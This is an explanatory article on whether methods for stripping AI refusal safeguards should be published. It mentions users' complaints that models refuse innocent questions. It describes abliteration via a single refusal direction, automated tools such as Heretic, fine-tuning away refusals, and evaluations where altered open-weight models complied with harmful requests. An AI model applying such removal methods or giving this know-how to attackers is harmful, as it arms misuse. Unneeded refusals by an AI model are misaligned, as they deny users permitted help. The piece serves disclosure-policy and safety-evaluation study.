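# Should methods for removing AI safeguards be published? Open research, private use and what defenders learn

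## What is safety removal, and what are the two sides arguing about?

Developers of AI chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a bomb or breaking into other people's computers. A model's safeguards consist of this training and the filters that screen what users send and what the model returns. Safety removal means changing a model so that it no longer refuses. Academic researchers and hobbyists have both found ways to do this, and many of them publish papers, code and sometimes the altered models. Supporters say that publishing shows everyone what the models can really do, and that the same work would continue in private if nobody published it. Critics say that publishing helps far more attackers than defenders. Defenders here means everyone who protects against misuse, including developers, outside researchers, security teams and governments.

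### Refusing and being unable

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, including chemistry, computer code and much else that its developer would not want it to pass on. Further training then turns the model into an assistant. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe this step as training for both instruction-following and safety, so that the model obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones. The large AI companies employ many people to teach their models when and how to refuse, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. Even so, users complain that models refuse innocent questions, and some harmful requests get through, for instance when phrased as a poem.

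The poem is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer wants it to refuse. A jailbreak doesn't change the model, so the model will still refuse the next person who makes the same request plainly. Safety removal changes the model itself so that it answers the plain request.

Safety removal works because refusal training hides knowledge without removing it. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people who work in policy, calls refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic". *Deep Ignorance*, a study that the explainer describes, instead trained fairly small models on text filtered to exclude material on biological risks. These models scored close to random chance on tests of that material and kept their general abilities. Removing refusals from such a model would expose very little, though the model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it.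 With an ordinary chat model, a refusal is no evidence either way about whether the model could have answered.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, by Bowen, Gleave and Cundy, defines the safety gap as the difference between the harmful tasks that a model performs with its safeguards on and those it performs with them off. A small gap may mean that the model is incapable of much harm, or that its safeguards are so poor that removing them makes no difference.

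Safeguards turned out to be shallower than expected. Arditi and colleagues examined 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine how a model behaves). In each, they found that refusal depended on a single direction in the model's internal activity, or roughly one recurring pattern. Abliteration, now a common form of safety removal, grew out of this finding and works by editing the model directly.

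Safety training is not the only kind of training that can be easily undone. Nous Research, an American laboratory, took a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and retrained it to stop giving answers that follow the Chinese government's line. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reports that answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% on the laboratory's own evaluation, and that the model remained as good at carrying out tasks. The extra training cost very little compared with the original. Many people who worry about safety removal would presumably welcome this project, but both are possible because anyone who holds a model's weights can change how its developer taught it to behave.

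### Why it matters who holds the weights

Most people use AI through hosted models, which run on the developer's computers and are available only through its service. The developer can watch for suspicious use, and outsiders can't alter the model. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or close the account. Because everyone uses the same service, a fix protects all users at once. Safeguards on hosted models are far from reliable, but the developer can keep fixing them.

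An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It works on the user's own machine without an internet connection, and the developer doesn't know what people ask it. If a method for removing its safeguards appears, the developer can build better ones into the next model but cannot recall the copies people already have. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such models "can be modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly." This matters more when the models are capable, and *The Open-Weight Problem* puts them only about three months behind hosted models on average.

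So publishing a jailbreak for a hosted model is quite different from publishing a removal method for an open-weight one. A hosted model's developer can respond while users try to exploit the jailbreak, but nobody can do that for open-weight models that have already been released.

### Six levels of disclosure

"Publish" can also mean several things. A person who has learned to remove a model's safeguards can release any of the following, listed from least to most usable.

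1. A measured result. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once researchers had removed its restrictions, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, recounts. The reader learns that the safeguards come off and what happens then, but not how to do it.
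2. A general description, such as the statement that refusal depends on one small part of a model's internal machinery. This tells a specialist where to look.
3. A full method, with enough detail for another researcher to repeat the work and check it.
4. Working code. The reader must be able to run it and perhaps adapt it, but need not understand why it works.
5. An automated tool, of which Heretic is the best known, that does the job for people with no expertise.
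6. A ready-made altered model. Somebody else has done the removal, and the user only downloads the result.

Each level requires less skill from the reader than the one before. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory but can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. Scientific value does not increase as much as ease of use. Other researchers need the method, and often the code, to check a result. It is harder to say what they learn from another altered model when many already exist, although it saves them some work.

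The boundaries are not firm, however. Measuring a safety gap means running the model with its safeguards off, so an open-source toolkit for measuring it, such as the one Bowen and colleagues released, is bound to be close to a toolkit for removing safeguards. Researchers also don't control what others build on their work. Arditi and colleagues wrote a research paper, and other people turned the idea into tools and altered models. By July 2026, Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, hosted thousands of these altered models. If there is demand for a method that has been published in full, somebody will probably automate it.

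Much of the dispute over publishing comes from people talking about different levels. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it was "not altogether helpful" for Hugging Face to offer altered models to anyone. He was objecting to the last level, and someone could agree with him and still want the research published. Hugging Face instead draws its line by purpose. Its policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and in October it took down one altered model whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks. Other models with similar advertising stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

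### Who removes safeguards in private

An alternative to publication is closed private use, where someone removes a model's safeguards, or runs a model without them, and releases neither the method nor the model. Several quite different groups do this.

Developers remove safeguards from their own models to learn what the models can do when they don't refuse. They may also keep a version that never had refusals, which counts as a safety-removed model because the term covers any model that runs without refusals, whoever is responsible. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, points out that public leaderboards track the capability and price of AI models within hours of a release, whereas developers measure safety privately, by their own standards, and have no duty to publish the results. Government testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the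 US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also examine models, and they can keep their findings private too.

Security firms want models that will imitate an attacker so that they can test their clients' defences. In September 2026, SC Media reported on a company that sells access to safety-removed models for this purpose. It found that some firms valued such services, while others preferred to retrain existing models themselves. The seller had no robust check on its customers' identities, so its service fell short of vetted access, in which only approved people or organisations can use a less restricted model. Police forces may also have a use for altered models, to simulate terrorist attacks, according to Samuel Hunter of NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre.

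Criminals also look for ways around safeguards. Researchers at Alice found a user on a cybercrime forum asking how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls. Other people want a model that follows instructions without objection, some of them to produce pornography.

These groups have little in common except that they don't publish what they find. A developer that finds a weakness can train a better model, and a security firm can protect its paying clients, but when a criminal finds the same weakness, no defender learns about it.

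### The two arguments

Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 paper supplied the scientific basis for abliteration, has not settled on a side. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker in November 2026, when asked about the altered models now in circulation. Both sides can cite his paper. It revealed that the safeguards on many widely used models were fragile, which a government relying on them surely ought to know, but it also showed a great many people where the weakness was.

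The argument for open publication runs as follows.

1. Refusals hide capability, so tests of a model with its safeguards on understate the harm it could do.
2. People outside the developer need to see that capability in order to judge the model, regulate it or prepare for its misuse.
3. Attackers will find the methods anyway.
4. Therefore secrecy keeps defenders ignorant and does little to hinder attackers.

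Against this stands the argument for restraint.

1. Publication reaches people who would not have found the method themselves.
2. Some of these people will use it to do harm that they could not otherwise have done.
3. Nobody can repair an open-weight model once it is out.
4. Therefore publication adds attackers and leaves defenders with little to mend.

The critics' argument depends on the second premise, though they often leave it unstated. That premise is about uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available means. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, in effect denies that there is much. He told NPR that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, like a search engine, and that search engines already give criminals plenty of information. The comparison may hold for questions with textbook answers, but it fits poorly with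 Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, because search engines don't write code.

Supporters of publication say attackers would have the knowledge even if nobody had published it, while opponents say publication gives attackers help they need. These claims can both be true, because they concern different people. Woodward grants that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but still sees a gap between that and distribution on a mass scale. Hunter worries about a different sort of person, isolated and already drifting towards violence, who gets cheerful encouragement from an altered model. Such a person is unlikely to have worked out abliteration alone.

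The premises also support different kinds of disclosure. The premise that refusals hide a model's capabilities is a reason to publish measured results. The need for outsiders to check those results is a reason to publish methods, and perhaps code. Neither gives much support to uploading a finished model for anyone to use. Weidmann has a separate argument for that, unrelated to defenders. He says that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the present distribution of power will become permanent. Someone who accepts this will want altered models to be widely available even if security researchers learn nothing from them, so evidence about attackers and defenders will only partly answer the argument.

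### The displacement claim

Supporters of publication also claim that if publishing stopped, the work of removing safeguards would continue in private. This claim is broader than the argument that attackers will find the methods anyway, because it covers everyone who removes safeguards. The consequences would depend on who continued the work.

If academics stop working on removal methods but criminals continue, defenders lose a great deal and criminals lose little, which is what supporters of publishing fear. The loss is smaller if developers and government testers also continue, because the people best placed to build stronger safeguards keep learning how the present ones fail. Everyone else still loses the chance to check on them. So the displacement claim weakens the case for publishing when it is true of developers and governments.

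Hobbyists are harder to classify. Some would no doubt keep altering models for their own use. But even if this work continued at its present pace, keeping the altered models private instead of posting them on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them, would put far fewer safety-removed models into the hands of people who could never have made one.

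## When does publishing an attack help defenders more than attackers?

Programmers and soldiers give opposite advice about secrecy. The computer security slogan "there is no security through obscurity" means that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works. The Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" means that revealing information can help the enemy. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) asked when each is right. He was writing about topics such as firewalls and encryption, but the dispute over publishing methods for removing AI safeguards repeats much of that older debate.

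Swire separates two effects of disclosure. It may help attackers by showing them a weakness they would have missed, and it may help defenders by teaching them how to fix it or by alerting more of them. Either effect can be large or small, so there are four cases. If attackers learn little and defenders learn a lot, publishing is better, and this is the case open-source programmers have in mind. The reverse is true for an army, whose enemy would learn a great deal from a published map of its minefields while its own engineers would learn nothing. If both sides learn a lot, it may be best to share the information only among trusted defenders. If neither learns much, publishing makes little difference.

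Swire argues that computer security leans towards openness because attackers can try repeatedly. A hidden trap works best against the first attack, but someone who can easily probe a firewall thousands of times will learn where the traps are, so hiding them helps little. AI safeguards fit this description fairly well. A user of a hosted model can try one wording after another, although the developer may notice the attempts, and a person with an open-weight model can experiment privately for as long as they like.

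The open-source view rests on the assumptions that disclosure gives attackers little help, that it improves the design of defences, and that the better defences then spread to other people who need them. If any of these assumptions fails, secrecy is more useful than open-source advocates admit. The last assumption looks very doubtful for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined this question for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. After OpenAI decided in 2019 to release its language model GPT-2 in stages, people on both sides of the debate over publication were borrowing terms from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers were also borrowing that field's conclusions without checking whether the conditions behind them held for AI. Their framework splits the effects on attackers and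 defenders into parts that a researcher can examine separately. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, so research could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

How much publication helps an attacker depends partly on what the attacker would have known without it. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for having knowledge even if nobody had published it. An attacker might work out the method alone, which takes skill and equipment, or get it from another attacker. If one criminal learns to strip the refusals from a model and posts the result on a forum, everyone who reads the forum can get it, even if they are unskilled.

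To use published research, attackers also have to find it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Some papers contain nearly everything someone needs to do harm, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and further knowledge. Work meant for defenders can help attackers as well, since a detector's design shows them what to avoid.

Publication therefore makes the biggest difference to attackers of middling ability, who can apply a method but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". It excludes experts who don't need the help and people who can't use it. Its width depends on what the researcher releases. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone includes even very capable attackers, because hardly any of them would have found it independently. If someone publishes working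 code that exploits a software flaw, the zone extends to people with almost no expertise.

Each level of disclosure, from a paper to a finished altered model, therefore has its own zone, and the argument that attackers would have found the method anyway doesn't apply to every attacker. The determined criminals Alan Woodward described may well be above the zone. The isolated person who worries Samuel Hunter is below it when only a paper exists, and inside it once the altered model is on Hugging Face.

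### What defenders gain

Publication also does little for defenders who already have the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between giving defenders an insight they can build on and sounding an alarm. An alarm is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones attackers will find, but redundant when everybody can see the danger. By late 2026, anyone who follows the subject knows that refusals can be removed from open-weight models, so another demonstration adds little as an alarm. A paper that explained why they are so easy to remove might still help defenders.

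Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that defenders in AI are often large technology companies, whose many researchers may be more likely than any attacker to discover an attack independently. That weakens the case for publishing attacks to inform these companies, but not the case for informing small developers, government departments or university groups, the defenders whom supporters of publication usually mention.

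If the knowledge is new to defenders, they need people to work on it, so one factor in the framework is how many more individuals and organisations will look for a solution because of the disclosure. Another is whether a solution exists, which depends partly on whether the weakness is superficial or part of the system's basic design. Some attacks are easy to detect, which may be enough to stop or deter them, but a few are powerful enough to overwhelm any defence. Refusal training that leaves the dangerous knowledge inside the model looks more like a weakness of basic design.

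A fix also has to reach the places that need it. The operator of a website can change its code once and protect every visitor. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The researcher came from computer security, where such publication was normal, but locksmiths called it irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks by hand in each building.

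Hosted models resemble the website and open-weight models resemble the locks, except that open-weight models are even harder to fix. A building's owner wants the new lock, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

Defenders can also protect whatever a model might be used to attack, instead of changing the model itself. A software company can repair the flaws that an altered model would find, and a bank can warn its staff about faked voices. Shevlane and Dafoe are pessimistic about this approach, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Software might detect the fake, but only if somebody monitored calls, paid for the computing and tolerated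 false alarms.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reached this by argument, mainly with generated text and faked voices in mind, so it doesn't automatically apply to removing safeguards. A safeguard on a hosted model is software that its developer can change, so in that respect it is closer to the computer security cases they contrast with AI.

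### An illustration in numbers

A simple model shows how these factors combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose the harm would be 100 if every would-be attacker had a removal method and there were no new defences. Let *p* be the share of attackers who would get the method even if nobody published it, and *f* the share of harm prevented by defences that exist only because of publication. If nobody publishes the method, the harm is 100*p*. If someone does, every attacker has it, but the new defences reduce the harm to 100(1 − *f*). Publication is better when *f* is greater than 1 − *p*, the share of attackers who would get the method only through publication.

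Suppose half of attackers would get the method anyway, so *p* = 0.5. If the method works on a hosted model and the developer can repair most of the damage, *f* might be 0.8. Secrecy then leaves harm of 50, and publication leaves 20. If the method works on open-weight copies that people have already downloaded, *f* might be only 0.1. Publication then leaves harm of 90, while secrecy still leaves 50. With so little defensive benefit, publication leaves less harm than secrecy only if nearly every attacker would have gotten the method anyway. If *p* = 0.95, for example, publication leaves 90 and secrecy leaves 95.

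A researcher can also publish the results and withhold the method. Then only the attackers who would have had the method anyway can use it, and the defences prompted by the results alone avert a share *f′* of the harm. The remaining harm is 100*p*(1 − *f′*).

| Case | *p* | *f* | *f′* | Harm if nothing is published | Harm if only results are published | Harm if the method is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
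| Hosted model that the developer can repair | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Open-weight copies already downloaded | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 50 | 47.5 | 90 |
| The same copies, when nearly all attackers get the method anyway | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 95 | 90.25 | 90 |

For the repairable model, publishing only results gives up much of the benefit, because defenders need the method to build a good repair. For the downloaded copies, publishing only results is slightly better than silence and far better than full publication. In the last row, the two kinds of publication are nearly tied, so on these numbers even someone who is sure that attackers will find everything has only a weak reason to insist on releasing the method.

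The model's largest omission is what developers learn for later AI models. The value *f* = 0.1 counts only harm from copies already in circulation, but a published attack may also show developers how to make the next model harder to alter. Suppose each later model also puts 100 points at stake, and the lessons of publication avert 60% of that harm. Publication then leaves 40 points of harm per model, compared with 50 under secrecy, so it would take four later models to make up for the 40 points lost on the first. Someone who expects large and lasting lessons can therefore favour publication even when it increases harm in the short run. If the lessons are small, or attackers overcome each new safeguard as fast as developers build it, the loss is never recovered.

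The model also assumes that publication lets every attacker use the method, which a technical paper doesn't do. If only 60% of attackers could use the method after reading the paper, full publication in the middle row would leave 54 instead of 90, not much worse than secrecy. An automated tool would raise that number again. Publishing results might help attackers too, since knowing that something is possible gives them a reason to try it.

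Finally, "secrecy" in the model means that no defender learns anything, but in practice the finder can tell the developer and nobody else. If a private warning led to the same repair of the hosted model, the harm would be 10, half of what remains after publication. Software researchers do roughly this when they warn a vendor first and publish later. However, the developer might not bother with the repair if nobody else knew about the attack.

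### Deciding for one paper or for a whole field

Researchers often say that if they don't publish something, another group soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe list this as another way attackers might get the knowledge, but they advise researchers to leave it out of the decision and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

To see why, suppose, using the numbers above, that ten groups are all close to the same removal method for an open-weight model. Each expects that at least one of the other nine will publish, so each puts *p* at 0.95. Publishing then appears slightly less harmful than staying silent (90 against 95), so all ten publish. If all ten had held back, only half of attackers would have got the method and the harm would have been 50. Together the groups did 40 points more harm than that, even though each calculated correctly given what it expected of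 the others.

A single researcher doesn't control the field, and if one group of the ten is going to publish regardless, restraint by the other nine achieves little. The field-wide question is therefore more useful to conferences, journals, funders and platforms, which set rules for many people, than to a hobbyist deciding whether to upload some code. An individual can still use it to check their own reasoning, because it is convenient for an ambitious researcher to believe that someone else will publish anyway.

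The benefits of publishing also need to be judged across the whole field. Withholding one paper does defenders very little harm, but if researchers withheld all their work on broken safeguards, outside defenders would have almost nothing to build on.

### How often do other people find the same flaw?

Software security researchers have dealt with these questions for decades, and some of their measurements are relevant to *p*. When two people independently find the same flaw in a program, specialists call it rediscovery or a collision.

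*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. A zero-day flaw has no publicly released fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Over a year, outsiders found and disclosed a median of 5.76% of the flaws in the collection. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. Exploits and their flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public.

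*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates with a different measure. It examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that two different parties had reported. The share was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. These figures come from a revised version of the paper; the first version gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because the researchers had mistaken automatic duplicates from Google's own testing software for independent finds.

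The two studies' results differ largely because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds flaws already found by a private group that looks for flaws it can use. Such a group may search in different places and with different techniques than the public does. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties report the same flaw to the company responsible, usually before a patch appears. Both methods miss attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry most about rediscovery by adversaries who also work in secret, while the RAND figure measures only how often flaws become public.

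Both rates measure rediscovery, the chance that anyone else finds a particular flaw, while the model's *p* is the share of attackers who end up with it. If the second finder sells the flaw widely, *p* will be high, but if a spy agency finds it and tells nobody, *p* will be close to zero. Even so, annual rates of roughly 6% to 22% are hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers will soon find whatever defenders hide. They also cast some doubt on Shevlane and Dafoe's view that counterfactual possession is likely for software flaws.

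If we take the overall rate of 12.7% at face value as *p*, publication is justified only if the resulting defences avert more than 87% of the harm. Software patches can plausibly do that. A patch often takes only weeks to write, closes the hole completely, and reaches many users through automatic updates. The vendor can also have it ready before the details are published. So the case for openness in software seems to rest mainly on patches, and much less on the claim that someone would inevitably discover the flaw. People who apply this case to open-weight models usually argue that discovery is inevitable, but they can't rely on patches there.

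They may be right that discovery is more likely for AI. A flaw in Chrome is one of thousands, and a person could search for years in the wrong place. Arditi and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in all 13 models they examined, and anybody who wants to disable refusals already knows what to look for. Software rates are probably lower than *p* for safety removal, but we can't tell from them how much lower.

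Ablon and Bogart also point out that a low collision rate may mean either that flaws are very hard to find or that there are so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. In the second case, repairing a single flaw protects people only modestly, because an attacker can use another. Similarly, if there were many independent ways to remove safeguards, a developer who blocked one published method would raise *f* by very little.

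### Does publicity produce repairs?

Supporters of disclosure have long argued that companies repair flaws faster when the public knows about them. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* and found that disclosure did speed up patches. A 2016 post on the blog The Shape of Code presented a plot of data the researchers had made available, covering 2001 to 2003, as a challenge to this belief. But such a raw comparison can mislead, because a flaw's seriousness may affect both whether people announce it and how quickly the vendor responds, so disclosed and undisclosed flaws may have differed from the start.

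A publication deadline can push a vendor to fix a flaw before the details become public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models how long a vendor should have to prepare a patch before disclosure, since that period affects both the speed and the quality of the repair. A deadline only works if the vendor can repair the product, so it does nothing for copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

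Even willing defenders may not fix flaws as fast as they are found. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, went through the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger and counted 5,276 as real and distinct. Only 217 of these, about 4%, were marked "fixed". Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, but not yet the remaining 193.

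The gap between findings and fixes was widening, with nearly 12,000 more findings and 15 more fixes since September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Fixes lag partly because people have to check what the AI reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, said he had received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities. By early October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

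These numbers make the project look worse than it is, because the ledger covers only open-source software. It omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Some of those companies have moved fast. Anthropic reported in its first update on the project that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, while some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports so they had time to write fixes.

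The same sort of knowledge can produce a very different *f* depending on who receives it. A company with a paid security team patches the reported flaw, while a volunteer adds the report to a backlog. It also matters that Anthropic sent these reports privately. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) explains that finders usually keep a new flaw secret for 90 days or until a patch is available. If somebody had published all the details on a fixed date, regardless of progress on patches, attackers would have had thousands of unrepaired flaws to choose from.

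### Who uses published hacking tools?

Security researchers publish working attack tools as well as flaws, often so that organisations can test their own defences. This is the closest parallel in software to releasing an automated tool for removing AI safeguards, and it has caused much the same dispute. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, summarises critics as saying that it gives adversaries free weapons they would otherwise have to develop at their own expense. The point about expense is a good one, and it is missing from the model above. An attacker who can download a tool today has an advantage over one who would need six months to build it, even though both would eventually "have it anyway".

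Supporters reply that free tools educate new researchers and let defenders probe their own systems. Little research supported either side when Paul Litvak, then at the security company Intezer, began the work behind *The OST map* to find out who was using the tools. He gathered data on 129 of them, according to Information Security Buzz (2020), and looked for their use by groups ranging from low-level gangs to state-sponsored hackers. His team made fingerprints from the tools' code and searched for matches in a database of millions of malware samples, according to PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*. Attackers most often adopted tools for hiding malicious code inside other programs' memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely.

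In *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware*, Litvak (2020) observed that unsophisticated attackers adopt published tools because they can't do the research and development themselves. References to the tools were also steadily increasing. This is reasonable evidence that criminals use what researchers publish, but it can't show how much harm they would have done without it, or how many attacks defenders prevented by practising with the same tools.

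Publication did give defenders one advantage. When many attackers use the same public code, defenders can learn to recognise it. Few legitimate programs contain the functions in that code, so Intezer could teach security teams to search for files that did. The advantage is smaller for methods that remove a model's safeguards, because an altered model running on a criminal's own computer never has to be on the victim's. A defender may see the scam message or malware the model wrote but has no copy of the model to recognise.

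### When no patch exists

Publication has most often looked dangerous in biology. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that knowing how to make a dangerous virus helps defenders only if they can use that knowledge, and some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Decades of work have not produced a vaccine for HIV. Publication helps defenders more when a treatment can be developed in a reasonable time. Shevlane and Dafoe see nuclear engineering as an even clearer case where publication is little use to defenders, because a blueprint for a uranium enrichment centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

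The best-known dispute of this kind concerned H5N1 bird flu, a virus that rarely infects people but kills many of those it infects. By late 2011, a Dutch laboratory and an American one had produced altered versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. An American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. Supporters of full publication argued that scientists who monitor wild bird flu needed to know which mutations to watch for. The board withdrew its objection in March 2012 after considering revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full that year.

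The board had at first recommended publishing the results without the method. One practical obstacle was that nobody had a working system for passing the missing details to the scientists and health officials who had good reason to see them. Without such a system, *f′* falls towards what defenders can do with the results alone, and the pressure to publish everything grows.

Repeating the experiments required a virology laboratory and the training to use it, so even full publication put the method within reach of rather few people. That protection is much weaker for removing AI safeguards, which requires only an ordinary computer.

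## What do tests without safeguards reveal about a model's real capability?

The case for publication starts from the premise that refusals hide what a model can do. For example, while preparing to release its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested it on long written questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The model scored zero because it refused to answer, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). When they trained a copy to stop refusing and gave it extra training in biology, the copy scored higher than the experts.

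A score on a dangerous task mixes willingness with ability, because a refusal earns the same mark as a wrong answer. Testers can separate the two by running the same model with its safeguards on and off. If the score jumps when they are off, the model already had the ability. If the score stays low, either the model can't do the task or removing the safeguards damaged it. Testing the model on harmless questions as well helps to show which, since a damaged model will probably do worse on those too.

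### How the gap changes with size

The toolkit that Bowen and colleagues released came with a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). The study measured the safety gap in Meta's Llama-3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to each model and compare its replies with experts' answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous, so they measured the models' willingness to answer separately from their ability.

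The willingness test consisted of 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, and an automated grader decided whether each model had complied. The ability test was multiple-choice and covered related but mostly harmless biology. It used the option the model rated most probable, so even a model that was about to refuse gave a usable answer. Multiplying the compliance rate by the accuracy gave a rough score for what the researchers call effective dangerous capability.

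The models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests with safeguards on, and with up to 95% once they were removed. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely affected it. If both of these models complied with 95% of requests, their combined scores (compliance multiplied by accuracy) would be 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards on, nearly every model scored below 0.05 whatever its size. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model that complied more often even before its safeguards were removed. The gap between scores with and without safeguards also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models.

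Anyone who tested only the released versions would therefore have seen flat scores while the models' underlying knowledge kept growing. This is good evidence for the premise, but the size of the scores means little, because a model that always complied and guessed at random among four answers would score 0.25. The multiplication also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that this may overstate the danger. The trend within a family of models is more reliable than any single score.

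The study also weakens the case for removing safeguards as a research tool. Its accuracy figures came from questions that models rarely refuse, so the testers didn't need to remove any safeguards to find that larger models know more. Removing them did prove that the safeguards came off at every size and left the knowledge intact. That was worth establishing in 2025, but researchers learn less each time they repeat it.

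### A worst-case test before a release

Someone who wants to misuse a model may remove its refusals and also train it to be more capable. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it further. They cut the refusal rate of a copy of gpt-oss to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. Then they trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

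The extra training helped considerably in biology. But on OpenAI's own tests, the trained model scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one measure and lower on all the others. On four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 when both could browse the web. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

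The training did little to improve the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there was no hidden ability to uncover. It failed for other reasons, such as misjudging time limits, handling its tools badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. In simulated computer networks, every model the researchers tested scored zero without hints.

These results informed OpenAI's decision to release the model. To reach OpenAI's internal threshold of "High" capability in biology, a model must give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered copies fell below High in both fields. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the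 level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI released gpt-oss but did not release the altered copies.

A developer that wants to release a model is not a neutral judge of whether it should. But this test was much harder to pass than the usual check of whether the released version refuses harmful requests, and OpenAI published enough about it for others to criticise. Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in their own reasoning. If every developer shows only that its model is little more dangerous than those already available, small increases can add up to a dangerous level without any one release appearing to matter.

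### When the model doesn't refuse in the first place

By contrast, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers the model only with its built-in refusals in place. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, so anyone running it on their own machine could remove the refusals. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

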